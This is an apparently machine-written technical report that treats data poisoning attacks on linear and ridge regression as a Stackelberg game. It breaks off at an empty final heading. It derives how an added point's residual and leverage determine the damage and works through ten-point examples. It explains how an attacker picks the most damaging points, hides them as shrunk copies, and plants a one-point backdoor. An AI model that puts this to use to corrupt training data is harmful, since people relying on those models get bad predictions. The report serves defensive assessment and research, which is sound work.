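# Data poisoning attacks on linear regression as a game between attacker and learner

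## Linear regression and what a poisoning attack does to it

Linear regression predicts a number, such as a house price or a drug dose, as a weighted sum of other numbers. The method is old but still widely used, and it needs little computation and is easy to inspect. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) lists insurance, lending and personalised medicine among the fields that use regression. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) adds aircraft engine monitoring and industrial quality control.

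A data poisoning attack corrupts a linear regression model through its training data. The attacker adds a small number of points, and the learner fits the regression to all the data it receives. The learner still correctly finds the weights with the smallest error on that data, but the attacker's points make the resulting model predict badly for honest cases.

### The model and its loss

Each training point pairs a list of features, x, with a response, y. For a rented flat the features might be floor area and distance from the nearest station, and the response the monthly rent. The model is

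f(x) = w·x + b

where w holds one weight for each feature, w·x is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights, and b, the intercept, is the prediction when every feature is zero. A categorical feature such as the neighbourhood enters as a group of columns, one per category, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the rest.

A point's residual is y − f(x), the amount by which the prediction misses. To fit the model to n points, the learner chooses the w and b that minimise

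L(w, b) = (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ Ω(w).

The first term is the mean squared error (MSE) on the training points. The second is a penalty on large weights, which discourages the model from following accidents of the training data, and λ sets its strength. The common varieties of linear regression differ only in the penalty:

- Ordinary least squares has none.
- Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks them towards zero.
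- LASSO penalises the sum of their absolute values, which sets some weights to exactly zero and so drops features from the model.

Papers scale the ridge penalty differently, so their values of λ are not directly comparable. Jagielski and colleagues multiply λ by half the sum of squared coefficients, while *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025) uses the full sum. A λ of 0.1 in the 2025 paper therefore corresponds to 0.2 in the earlier one.

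Squaring the residuals makes linear regression vulnerable to poisoning. A residual of 0.5 adds 25 times as much to the loss as a residual of 0.1, so minimizing the loss will increase many small residuals slightly to reduce one large one. This tradeoff is often reasonable with clean data, but it is a poor one when an attacker has deliberately added the point with the large residual.

A low error on the training points is weak evidence of a good model, because the learner chose the weights to make that error low. The usual test is the MSE on points that were not used in the fitting. To measure an attack, the model is fitted once without the poisoning points and once with them, and the two versions are compared on clean test data. Jagielski and colleagues take the difference between the two errors as the attack's success. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine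 learning, observes that attacks of this sort usually show up in ordinary performance metrics because the degradation is large. But this depends on having test points the attacker never touched. If the learner splits one contaminated pool into training and test data, the test data will also contain poisoning points, and the model will be judged partly on how well it predicts values the attacker chose.

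### Adding points, altering points and changing inputs

NIST defines data poisoning as either inserting new training samples or modifying existing ones. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) point out in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that an attacker who modifies existing records must first break into the learner's database, whereas adding records requires only that the learner collects data from several sources, some of them open to outsiders. The attacker can submit the points directly or put them on the web and wait for someone to collect them. The paper studies image classifiers, but the distinction applies equally to regression because it concerns access to data. From here on, this report considers an attacker who adds points and leaves the honest ones unchanged.

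Poisoning differs from evasion, which happens after training. An evasion attacker changes an input to the trained model, and in a linear model, changing the features by δ changes that one prediction by w·δ. Poisoning changes w and b, and therefore every later prediction. However, a poisoner cannot change the model directly. The attacker adds points to the training data before the learner refits the model, and so must anticipate the refit when choosing them. This makes the choice a bilevel problem, an optimisation that contains another player's optimisation.

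### How outsiders come to supply training data

Many models need regular retraining on new data, and Jagielski and colleagues argue that this has made poisoning easier. For instance, security analysts train threat detectors on indicators of compromise, the traces an intrusion leaves behind. They get these from online platforms such as VirusTotal, where attackers can also submit indicators. In medicine, proposals to adjust treatment in real time rely on measurements crowdsourced from many patients. Someone who controls a few of the measuring devices could send false readings, and the model trained on them would be used for all the other patients.

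Attackers can also poison the attack detectors used in industrial plants. Plant signals drift as equipment ages, so operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant. According to NIST, an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, and the detector will then miss the real attack later.

An attacker can contribute a harmful share of a dataset without the help of an organisation. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) examines a dataset for predicting doses of the blood thinner Warfarin. The dataset's 59 contributors each supplied 1.7% of the records on average, and a poisoning rate of 2% raised the median error of the dose predictions by 29%. Possible attackers described in the paper include a malicious doctor, an underpaid carer and a company that wants to harm a competitor's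 reputation.

The well-known real incidents of poisoning involve systems other than regression. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned offensive statements from its users, and a group of extremists who submitted mislabelled photographs to corrupt Google's image search. The case for taking the threat to regression seriously rests on experiments and on who can access the data, and a documented attack would strengthen it.

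### The attacker's goal

An attacker may want to raise the model's error on all predictions or only on chosen ones. Jagielski and colleagues call the first an availability attack, because it makes the model useless to everyone who relies on it, and the second an integrity attack.

An attacker who wants to control particular predictions of a regression can aim for an exact number. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) shows how an attacker can train a hidden pattern into a linear regression with a single poisoning point. Later, the attacker adds the same pattern to an input and adjusts its strength until the prediction reaches the desired value. This requires access to the inputs as well as the training data. Other attacks push the fitted weights in a particular direction, which would matter most where people interpret the weights as findings.

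This section considers availability attacks, which raise the overall MSE on clean data. Most work on poisoning regression has studied these attacks, but the same mathematics applies to integrity attacks if the attacker's objective is computed only over the points of interest. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues object that maximum damage is too simple a goal. A learner who notices the attack may discard the whole training set, so the attacker achieves nothing. A patient attacker would accept less damage per point to avoid detection.

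### The attacker's knowledge

A white-box attacker knows the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and perhaps the fitted weights. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers assume it because it allows a worst-case analysis, and Cinà and colleagues find the assumption particularly helpful for evaluating defences. White-box knowledge does not necessarily include the defence; Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who knows everything else.

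Jagielski and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who has no access to the training data but can collect a substitute set of similar records. The attacker knows the features and the algorithm, fits a copy of the model to the substitute data, and designs the poisoning points against the copy. NIST would class this attacker as gray-box and reserves "black-box" for one with minimal knowledge of the system, who may only be able to submit inputs and see the predictions. Müller and colleagues assume a smaller substitute dataset and an attacker who does not even know what type of regression the learner uses. Because usage varies, it helps to check how much the attacker knew when a paper reports a successful black-box attack. Here, "black-box" means any attack made without the training data.

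### The attacker's capability

The attacker's capability depends on how many points it can add and what values those points may take. The usual assumption is that each value must lie within the range of the training data. Some limit is necessary because in ordinary least squares a single point with an extreme enough response can move the predictions by any amount. The limit also reflects the fact that basic screening would catch implausible values. As Müller and colleagues remark, a room temperature of −400 degrees Celsius would arouse suspicion. Categorical features must also be consistent, since a record that placed one flat in two neighbourhoods would be invalid.

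Within the permitted range, the attacker may control the responses, the features or both. Jagielski and colleagues allow both. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues let the attacker choose the features but hold the responses fixed, which they say follows earlier work and keeps their comparison fair. The attacker in a 2026 study by Suvak and others also chooses features, according to the summary in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026). Fixed responses are realistic in some situations, such as when a patient's device reports the features and a laboratory measures the outcome. If the attacker can also set the responses, the worst case calculated with fixed responses cannot exceed the true worst case and may be well below it.

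Researchers disagree about how many poisoning points to allow the attacker. Jagielski and colleagues note that earlier work rarely considered an attacker with more than 20% of the training set. They argue that an attacker can reasonably control only a small fraction of the participants in a crowdsourcing project or of the packets on a network, and that learning an accurate regression may not be feasible with contamination much above 20%. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues think larger shares are realistic when the data come from sensors. Industrial plants tend to buy sensors from a few suppliers, so many devices have the same vulnerability, and an attacker who compromises one can take over the others with negligible extra effort. Both arguments seem right for the settings they describe. When assessing a particular regression, it is better to count its independent sources of data than to adopt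 20% as a rule.

### Why regression differs from classification

Most research on poisoning concerns classification, in which the model assigns each case to one of a few classes, and work on regression came later. Jagielski and colleagues describe their work as the first to poison linear regression, but Carnerero-Cano and colleagues credit Mei and Zhu with an earlier attack on a family of learners that included it. The claim to be first is therefore more accurate for the systematic study of these attacks than for the idea.

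Attacks on classifiers have to be adapted for regression because the response is continuous. An attacker poisoning a two-class classifier can give a point either the right label or the wrong one, and early attacks flipped the label and then adjusted the features. In regression the attacker also chooses how wrong the response is, which matters because of the loss. Under the hinge loss, a standard choice for linear classifiers, each training point acts on the fitted weights with a strength between 0 and 1, whereas under squared error the strength is proportional to the point's error, as *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* explains. For the same features, a response 0.8 away from the prediction therefore acts on the weights eight times as strongly as one 0.1 away.

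The same freedom helps an attacker hide. Anyone who looks at a mislabelled photograph can see the error, but a rent somewhat above the model's prediction could be an attack or the genuine rent of a flat with a good view.

### Notation

The learner fits the model to n clean training points and p poisoning points. It rescales each feature and the response to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting the smallest value and dividing by the range. The attacker's points must stay within these bounds.

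When the response is scaled to run from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, or a tenth of the response's range. If rents run from 500 to 2,500 a month, that is an error of 200. An MSE of 0.25 is a natural threshold for a ruined model, because predicting 0.5 for every case can never exceed it. A poisoned regression with a higher MSE does worse than ignoring the features.

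Researchers measure the size of an attack in two ways. One is the ratio of p poisoning points to n clean points, α = p/n. The other is the poisoning rate, the attacker's share of the whole training set, which is p/(n + p), or α/(1 + α). Lu and colleagues state the attacker's budget as a ratio to the clean data, while Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use the share of the total. Jagielski and colleagues write the rate as clean points over total points, evidently a slip, since the value they then give is α/(1 + α). The two measures are nearly equal for small attacks, as an α of 2% is a rate of 1.96%, but the gap grows with the size of the attack. With 250 poisoning points and 1,000 clean ones, α is 25% and the rate is 20%.

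## How far one added point moves the fitted line

For ordinary least squares, an attacker who knows the clean data can calculate exactly how an added point will change the learner's fit. The damage to clean predictions depends on two numbers, the point's residual under the clean fit and its leverage, which measures how strongly its features let it move the fitted line.

### The learner's response

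Give every training point one extra feature that always equals 1, so that the intercept b becomes one more entry in w. Let X be the table of clean features with one row per point, Y the column of clean responses, and A = XᵀX. The least-squares weights w₀ satisfy

A w₀ = XᵀY.

This equation means that if you multiply each clean residual by that point's value for any one feature and add up the results, you get zero. It has a single solution as long as no feature is an exact linear combination of the others.

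The attacker now adds a point with features x and response y. The learner solves the same equation with one more term on each side:

(A + xxᵀ) w₁ = XᵀY + xy.

Write the new weights as w₁ = w₀ + d and replace XᵀY with A w₀. What remains is

A d = x (y − w₁·x).

The bracket is the point's residual under the new fit. Call it s, so that d = A⁻¹x s. The shift d changes the prediction at x by x·d = hs, where

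h = xᵀA⁻¹x

is the point's leverage. If the residual under the old fit was r = y − w₀·x, then s = r − hs, which gives s = r/(1 + h). The weights therefore change by

w₁ − w₀ = A⁻¹x · r/(1 + h).

In *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, Li, Lai and Cui (2020) derive the same expression from the Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard identity for updating the inverse of a matrix. They use A for the inverse (XᵀX)⁻¹, so their A is the A⁻¹ above.

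With a single feature and no intercept, h is x²/Σxᵢ², the square of the new point's feature divided by the sum of the squares already in the data. With an intercept, h is 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², where x̄ is the average of the clean data, so h grows with the point's distance from that average.

### The damage to clean predictions

If eᵢ is a clean point's residual under the old fit, its new residual is eᵢ − xᵢ·d. Squaring and adding over the clean points gives

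Σeᵢ² − 2d·Σxᵢeᵢ + dᵀA d.

The middle term is zero because of the equation that w₀ satisfies. The last term is the damage, and substituting the formula for d turns it into

r²h/(1 + h)².

This is the rise in total squared error on the clean training points, and dividing it by n gives the rise in MSE. The rise will be similar on held-out points if their features resemble those of the training points.

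The clean residuals no longer appear. Jagielski and colleagues prove more generally that, for any set of poisoning points, replacing every clean response with the clean model's prediction changes neither the poisoned fit nor the direction in which the attacker should move a point. Noise in the clean responses raises the learner's initial error but does not change how much error the attack adds, so a noiseless example loses nothing essential.

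For a fixed leverage, damage grows with the square of the residual. For a fixed residual, damage rises with leverage until h = 1, where it peaks at r²/4, and then falls. The refitted model moves exactly halfway to the poisoning point at h = 1, and less than that at lower leverage. At much higher leverage it moves nearly all the way, but by changing weights that have little effect on its predictions for the clean points.

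The extreme case is a feature that no clean point uses, such as the column for a neighbourhood with no flats in the data. A poisoning point that uses this feature can set the feature's weight without changing any other prediction. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* proves that, in regularised regression, the clean and poisoned models make identical predictions on clean data if those data have zero mean and zero variance along the poisoning point's direction. An attacker can use this to hide a backdoor, but not to raise the MSE.

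### A ten-point example

In this example, a learner fits a line through the origin to ten clean points with x = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1.0 and y = 0.3x. The clean slope is 0.3 and the MSE is zero. A is the single number Σx² = 3.85.

Suppose the attacker adds the point (1, 1). The clean line predicts 0.3 there, so r = 0.7, and the leverage is 1/3.85 = 0.26. The slope rises by 0.7/(3.85 + 1) = 0.144, to 0.444. Each clean prediction is then off by 0.144x, and since the average of x² is 0.385, the clean MSE is 0.144² × 0.385 = 0.0080. One added point out of eleven therefore causes a typical error of 0.09, or 9% of the response's range.

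| Added | Residual r | Leverage h | New slope | Clean MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 0.300 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.70 | 0.260 | 0.444 | 0.0080 |
| (1, 1) twice | 0.70 | 0.260 each | 0.539 | 0.0220 |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.85 | 0.065 | 0.404 | 0.0041 |
| (0.1, 1) | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.325 | 0.0002 |
| (1, 0) | −0.30 | 0.260 | 0.238 | 0.0015 |

The point (0.5, 1) has a larger residual than (1, 1) but only a quarter of the leverage, and it does about half the damage. The point (0.1, 1) has the largest residual in the table but does almost no damage. The point (1, 0) has as much leverage as (1, 1), but it lies below the line, which is already close to the bottom of the range, so its residual is smaller.

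### What the learner can see afterwards

The poisoning point looks less like an outlier after the refit because the line has moved towards it. The residual of (1, 1) falls from 0.70 to 0.56 with one copy of the point and to 0.46 with two.

Textbooks usually calculate leverage with the point already in the data. This gives the hat value, h/(1 + h), which lies between 0 and 1. According to teaching notes from Carnegie Mellon University, a point with a hat value near 1 will have a residual near zero, and a hat value of twice the number of weights divided by the number of points is worrisomely large. For eleven points and one weight, that threshold is 0.18. The poisoning point (1, 1) and the honest point at x = 1 both have a hat value of 0.21, so both would attract attention. Leverage depends only on the features, so it can be used to find the points that could do damage, but not to tell which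 of them do.

Statisticians have long combined leverage and residuals to find individual points that distort a fit. Chatterjee and Hadi (1986), in *Influential Observations, High Leverage Points, and Outliers in Linear Regression*, found a bewildering number of such measures and concluded that three of them, along with some plots, were enough. But a check that removes one point at a time can miss points that distort the fit together. With two copies of (1, 1) in the data, removing one only lowers the slope from 0.539 to 0.444, which leaves the model badly poisoned.

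### Several copies of a point

If the attacker adds the same point k times, the derivation goes through with kxxᵀ in place of xxᵀ. The total damage is

r²k²h/(1 + kh)².

While kh is small, the damage grows nearly as the square of k, because each copy moves the predictions by about the same amount and the loss squares the combined movement. In the example, adding a second copy of (1, 1) multiplies the clean MSE by 2.75. With more copies the growth slows, and the damage approaches r²/h as the line approaches the poisoning point. For (1, 1), the limiting line has a slope of 1 and a clean MSE of 0.189.

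*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) finds the same pattern in kernel ridge regression, a nonlinear relative of ridge regression. The effect of m nearly identical poisoning points on a chosen prediction is proportional to m/(c + κm), where c and κ are constants, so it grows in proportion to m at first and then levels off. Unlike the linear formula, this result assumes that the poisoning points dominate the clean ones at the attacked prediction.

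The formula for copies also shows how damage scales with the size of the dataset. If the number of clean points grows while their features keep the same spread, A grows in proportion to n and the leverage of any given point shrinks as c/n, for some constant c. An attacker who adds p = αn copies then raises the clean MSE by

r²α²c/(1 + αc)².

The number of poisoning points matters only through the ratio α. For points at (1, 1) in data spread like the ten-point example, c is 2.6. An α of 1% raises the MSE by 0.00012, an α of 10% by 0.0080 and an α of 25% by 0.029. Collecting more honest data therefore helps against an attacker with a fixed number of points, but not against one whose contribution grows in proportion to the dataset.

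### Why the allowed range matters

Without a limit on the response, the r² in the formula has no upper bound. A single point at (1, 10) moves the slope in the example from 0.3 to 2.3 and raises the clean MSE to 1.54. A point at (1, 100) is about a hundred times worse. Statisticians say that least squares has a breakdown point of zero, meaning that no share of bad points, however small, is safe.

Limits on the features matter less here. If y stays at 1 but x can take any positive value, the damage peaks at x ≈ 1.12, where the clean MSE is 0.0082, barely above the 0.0080 at x = 1. Leverage alone would favour x = 1.96, where h = 1, but the clean line rises towards y = 1 as x grows, so the residual shrinks. Negative features would help the attacker far more. At x ≈ −3.43, the clean line predicts about −1, the residual is 2.03, and the poisoned slope turns negative, with a clean MSE of 0.076.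 Rejecting values of x below zero therefore protects the learner much more here than rejecting those above one.

Limiting the number of points also does little to constrain the attacker unless the points' values are limited too. In a regression without an intercept, the refit depends on a poisoning point only through the products xxᵀ and xy. One point at (2, 2) contributes as much to these as four copies of (1, 1), and one at (10, 10) as much as a hundred copies. Li and colleagues cap the overall size of the point, √(‖x‖² + y²), instead of giving each value its own range. Under that cap, they solve exactly for the point that moves one chosen weight the furthest. In a later version of the paper, they show that the largest achievable change keeps growing as the cap rises in a simplified case with independent, standardised features.

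The equivalence also works in the other direction, which can make the attack harder to detect. An attacker can replace one conspicuous point with K copies, each shrunk by a factor of √K, and the learner will fit exactly the same model. In the example, four copies of (0.5, 0.5) have the same effect as one (1, 1), and each has a residual of 0.35 under the clean line instead of 0.70, but the attacker has to add four times as many points. The replacement is no longer exact when the learner fits an intercept, because the attacker cannot shrink the constant feature that the learner adds to every point.

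### Why strong points lie at the edges

The response of the most damaging point always lies at one end of its allowed range. Once the features are fixed, the damage is a constant times r², where r is the response's distance from the clean prediction, so the damage is largest at whichever end is further from that prediction. Müller and colleagues base their attack, *Flip*, on this fact alone. *Flip* takes the honest records whose responses are closest to one end of the range, keeps their features and moves each response to the other end.

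*Flip* needs no knowledge of the regression, so it cannot account for leverage. With a budget of one, it would pick the record at x = 0.1 from the ten clean points and produce (0.1, 1), which does almost no damage to a line through the origin. If the learner also fits an intercept, the same point has a leverage of 0.35 and raises the clean MSE to 0.018. The most damaging point in the allowed range is then (0, 1), which raises the clean MSE to 0.022 and changes the slope from 0.3 to −0.15, while (1, 1) raises the MSE only to 0.009. An assessor who tests a simplified version of the learner's model may therefore misidentify the most damaging point.

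The most damaging feature values are usually, but not always, at the edges of the allowed range. Leverage is a convex function of x, so over a box of allowed features it is largest at a corner. When the poisoning points are few compared with the clean data, kh stays well below 1 and more leverage means more damage, unless moving to the corner shrinks the residual too much. Jagielski and colleagues likewise observe that the most effective poisoning points are near corners. In a larger attack, however, the corner can be too far out. For the line through the origin, two copies at y = 1 do the most damage at x = 0.93, slightly inside the range, and the best x moves further inwards as the number of copies grows.

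A related result concerns database indexes that use a regression to predict a key's position in a sorted list. An attacker who inserts a key cannot choose its response, which is its rank, but the insertion raises the rank of every larger key by one. Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*, prove that the most damaging single key is always directly next to an existing one. As the new key moves across a gap between two existing keys, the error can fall and then rise but never rise and then fall, so its maximum is at an end of the gap. They measure the error on the poisoned set of keys, because the index has to find the inserted keys too, so the theorem does not transfer directly to clean MSE.

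Their work also shows that adding the best point one at a time can miss the best attack. For the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, the best single insertion is 12, and an attacker who then adds the best second key chooses 10. The best pair is 37 and 38, which includes neither. In their experiments, this greedy approach reached at least 93% of the optimal error in all 3,000 cases, but those cases had a single feature. With 30 features that each run from 0 to 1, the box of allowed values has about a billion corners, and the attacker must choose positions for all p points together.

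## Stating the attack as a game

Researchers model the choice of all p poisoning points as a two-player game. The attacker first adds the points, and the learner then refits the regression. The attacker tries to maximize the MSE on clean data, while the learner tries to minimize its training loss.

### The bilevel problem

Write P for the set of p poisoning points, and w* and b* for the weights and intercept that the learner ends up with. The attacker's problem is to

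maximise over P: (1/m) Σ (w*·xᵢ + b* − yᵢ)², summed over m clean points,

subject to two conditions. Every feature and response in P must lie between 0 and 1, and w* and b* must be the values that

minimise over w and b: (1/(n + p)) Σ (w·xⱼ + b − yⱼ)² + λ‖w‖², summed over all n + p training points.

Here ‖w‖² is the ridge penalty, the sum of the squared weights. The attacker measures the damage on the m clean points. Jagielski and colleagues use a separate clean set for this, such as a validation set, while Guedes-Ayala and colleagues use the clean training points.

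The poisoning points affect the attacker's objective only through w* and b*, which the learner chooses. In this bilevel problem, the attacker's optimisation is the upper level, and the learner's is the lower level, which enters the upper level as a constraint.

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, after the economist who described such games in 1934. One player, the leader, moves first, and the other, the follower, sees that move and responds. The leader finds its best move by backward induction, working out the follower's best response to every possible move and then picking the move whose response suits the leader best. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2019) describes this method for the general case.

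For the ten-point example with one poisoning point (x, y), the learner's response is the slope

w* = (1.155 + xy)/(3.85 + x²),

where 1.155 is the sum of the clean features times their responses. The attacker puts this into the clean MSE, 0.385(w* − 0.3)², and looks for the x and y between 0 and 1 that make it largest. The answer is (1, 1), the point that raised the clean MSE to 0.0080.

Ridge regression with many features also has an explicit response. If each x includes the constant feature and A and XᵀY are the clean-data quantities from the one-point derivation, the learner's weights are

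(A + Σ xⱼxⱼᵀ + (n + p)λJ)⁻¹ (XᵀY + Σ xⱼyⱼ),

where both sums run over the poisoning points and J is the identity matrix with a zero in the intercept's place. Substituting this into the attacker's objective leaves a single function of P. The function is continuous and the allowed range is closed and bounded, so a worst attack always exists. But each poisoning point appears inside the inverse, and the function can have many local peaks.

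### A learner that only refits

The learner in this game does not know that anyone has attacked the data, and it treats every point the same. *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) explicitly assumes that the learner carries out its usual optimisation even though the manipulated data may no longer be an independent sample from one source. Because the learner uses a fixed rule to turn a dataset into a model, an attacker who knows the rule and the clean data can run it in advance and see the result. A learner that expects poisoning would follow a different rule, so the attacker would have a different lower-level problem to solve.

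The order of moves matters even with such a simple follower. If the attacker chose P and the learner chose w without seeing each other's choices, the attacker would have no reason to prefer (1, 1) to a harmless point, because the clean MSE for any given w does not depend on P. The attacker gains from adding a point only because the learner refits after receiving it.

Lu and colleagues describe the same difficulty in computation. A simple algorithm for two-player problems improves each player's choice in turn while holding the other's fixed. When it is applied to poisoning, the attacker's gradient is zero and the algorithm makes no progress, so the attacker's algorithm has to include the learner's reaction.

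### Why the game is not zero-sum

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The attacker and the learner have opposed interests, but their game is not zero-sum because the attacker measures loss only on clean points, while the learner measures it on clean and poisoning points together. An attack can therefore greatly increase the learner's training loss without harming predictions on clean points.

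The single-point formulas make the difference precise. After a least-squares refit, the damage to the clean points adds r²h/(1 + h)² to the training loss, and the poisoning point's remaining residual adds r²/(1 + h)². Together the two terms come to

r²/(1 + h).

This is the increase in the learner's total training loss, and for a given residual it is largest when the leverage is zero. In the ten-point example, an attacker who maximised it would add (0, 1), which increases the total training loss by 1, compared with 0.39 for (1, 1). But every line through the origin predicts 0 at x = 0, so the added point leaves the slope at 0.3 and does no damage.

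Researchers have nevertheless used the zero-sum version, because it lets the attacker optimise the training loss directly. Lu and colleagues object that in one such method, by Koh, Steinhardt and others, the training loss need not reflect the effect on test data. The method deals with this by fixing a harmful target model in advance and requiring the poisoning points to fit it well. This requirement would exclude (0, 1), which no line through the origin can fit. It also makes the attack depend on the target, and Lu and colleagues find good targets hard to obtain for neural networks.

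### One best response or several

With ridge regression, the attacker has exactly one response to plan for. The loss is strictly convex for any λ above zero, meaning that the model halfway between two different models always has a lower loss than the average of their losses. Two models therefore cannot tie for the minimum, because the one halfway between them would have a lower loss than either. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues point out that this removes a decision bilevel problems often require, which is how the learner chooses among tied models.

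Ordinary least squares can have more than one solution. If no flat in the training data, honest or poisoned, belongs to a certain neighbourhood, any weight on that neighbourhood's column fits equally well. A clean test flat from that neighbourhood could then receive any prediction, depending on which solution the learner chooses.

Such ties are usually settled in one of two ways. The optimistic version of a bilevel problem assumes that the follower picks the tied response the leader likes most, and the pessimistic version assumes that the follower picks the one the leader likes least. When the attacker leads, the optimistic version gives the highest clean MSE, so it is the cautious choice for someone assessing a regression. Mei and Zhu's formulation is optimistic as written, because the attacker optimises over the data and the fitted model together and can therefore choose the tied model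 that best serves the attack.

Ties matter only for clean points outside the training set. Squared error is strictly convex in the predictions, so all tied models make the same prediction at every training point, and the same argument works for LASSO. The two versions therefore give the same answer if the assessor measures damage on the clean training points. If the assessor uses other points, the damage in the optimistic version may have no upper limit. In the neighbourhood example, it has no limit even before any attack, which reflects a badly specified regression more than a strong attacker. A practical solution is to model the rule that the learner's software uses to break ties. A common rule is to choose the solution with the smallest weights, which is also the limit of ridge regression as λ shrinks to zero, provided that both treat the intercept the same way.

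### How the formulation developed

According to Lu and colleagues, Liu and Chawla applied a Stackelberg game to a linear classifier in 2009, with an adversary who altered the whole training set. Mei and Zhu's 2015 paper presented a general version covering many learners and kinds of manipulation. Their version came from machine teaching, which studies how a teacher should choose examples so that a student learns a particular model. An attacker has the same problem, but wants the learner to end up with a harmful model.

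Mei and Zhu write D₀ for the original training data and D for the data after the attack. The attacker chooses D to minimise

R(θ_D) + E(D, D₀), where θ_D is the model that the learner fits to D.

The risk R measures how far the fitted model is from what the attacker wants. The effort E measures how much the attacker has changed the data; smaller changes are less likely to be noticed. The set of permitted datasets imposes hard limits, such as a maximum number of altered records. The bilevel problem for regression is a special case in which R is minus the clean MSE, E is zero, and each permitted dataset consists of D₀ plus p added points within the allowed range.

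Their linear regression example shows that the best attack depends on how effort is defined. The data are the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. Least squares gives a downward trend of 0.1 days a year, and the attacker wants to hide this sign of warming by altering the records. If effort is the sum of the squared changes, the best attack changes nearly every record slightly. By their formula, each record changes by 0.1 days for every year that separates it from 1950, so the attacker subtracts five days from the 1900 figure and adds five to the 2000 figure. If effort is the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack alters only the first or last year, by about 170 days. Both attacks flatten the trend, but only the second would be obvious on a plot.

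Jagielski and colleagues kept the bilevel structure in 2018 but dropped the effort term. Their attacker maximises the error within a fixed number of points and a fixed range of values. This is easier to use in an assessment because nobody has to decide how to weigh error against concealment. However, the attacker has no reason to be inconspicuous within those limits.

*Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization* (Şuvak, Anjos and colleagues, 2021) studies the bilevel problem itself. It first appeared as a technical report and was published in 2026. It keeps the same two players but replaces the learner's problem with its optimality conditions, so that a commercial solver can choose all the poisoning points at once. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues then added categorical features, which turn part of the upper level into yes-or-no choices.

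### Who commits first

In the bilevel problem, the learner's training procedure is fixed. A learner who knows about the threat can choose the procedure, and the result then depends on whether the learner chooses before or after the attack. The ten-point example is small enough to show this in full.

Suppose that the attacker can add either (1, 1) or (1, 0). The learner can use least squares or ridge regression with a penalty that adds 1 to Σx² in the denominator of the slope. With eleven training points, this is a λ of 1/11. The clean MSE in each case is:

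| Learner's procedure | Attacker adds (1, 1) | Attacker adds (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.00802 | 0.00147 |
| Ridge | 0.00180 | 0.00405 |

Ridge regression pulls the slope towards zero. This counteracts the point (1, 1), which pulls the slope up, so the slope is 0.368 instead of 0.444. But it reinforces the point (1, 0), which pulls the slope down, so the slope is 0.197 instead of 0.238.

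In this example, the ridge penalty w² equals the squared residual of a point at (1, 0), which is (w − 0)². A ridge learner who receives only clean data therefore fits the same slope (0.238) and has the same clean MSE (0.00147) as a least-squares learner who has received (1, 0) from an attacker. If the attacker sends (1, 0) to the ridge learner, the ridge learner fits the same slope as a least-squares learner who has received two such points.

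Both players now care about clean MSE, since the learner chooses the procedure for its effect on honest predictions. The choice between the four cells is therefore a zero-sum game, although the refit within each cell is not. Its value depends on the order of moves:

- If the learner sees the attack before choosing, it answers (1, 1) with ridge and (1, 0) with least squares. The attacker does better with (1, 1), and the clean MSE is 0.0018.
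- If the learner must commit first, the attacker answers least squares with (1, 1) and ridge with (1, 0). The learner does better with ridge, and the clean MSE is 0.00405.
- If both choose at once and may randomise, the expected clean MSE is 0.0034.

To find the randomised solution, let q be the probability that the learner uses least squares. The learner wants the same expected error whichever point arrives, so that the attacker cannot exploit the choice:

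0.00802q + 0.00180(1 − q) = 0.00147q + 0.00405(1 − q).

This gives q = 0.26. The attacker's corresponding strategy is to send (1, 1) with probability 0.29. The learner's guarantee of 0.0034 holds however the attacker plays, even if the attacker knows q, as long as the attacker doesn't learn the outcome of the draw before choosing a point.

A learner with more procedures to choose from can do better without hiding its choice. A penalty that adds 0.67 to Σx² gives a clean MSE of 0.0032 under both attacks, which is lower than the learner can achieve by randomising between the two original procedures. The learner still benefits from moving last. If it saw the attack before choosing a penalty, it could answer (1, 1) with a penalty of 2.33 and restore the slope to exactly 0.3, so the attacker would send (1, 0) instead and achieve a clean MSE of only 0.0015.

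For most real regressions, the relevant value is the one for a learner who commits first. The learner fits the weights after the attack, but it usually chooses a procedure long before, and an attacker may find out what that procedure is. The assessor should therefore judge each procedure by the worst attack against it. Testing ridge with an attack designed against least squares would give an error of 0.0018, less than half of what an informed attacker could cause.

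The comparison should also include the possibility of no attack. The clean data in this example have no noise, so without an attack ridge regression has no benefit and adds 0.00147 to the error. If the attacker sees the procedure and attacks with some probability, ridge has the lower expected error only when that probability is above 27%. With noisy data and many features, a moderate penalty often reduces the error on new points, so the case for ridge would be stronger there.

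Lu and colleagues also find that the order of play matters for neural networks, since swapping leader and follower changed their results considerably. They consider both orders realistic, depending on whether the defender knows about the threat.

### Games in which the learner moves first

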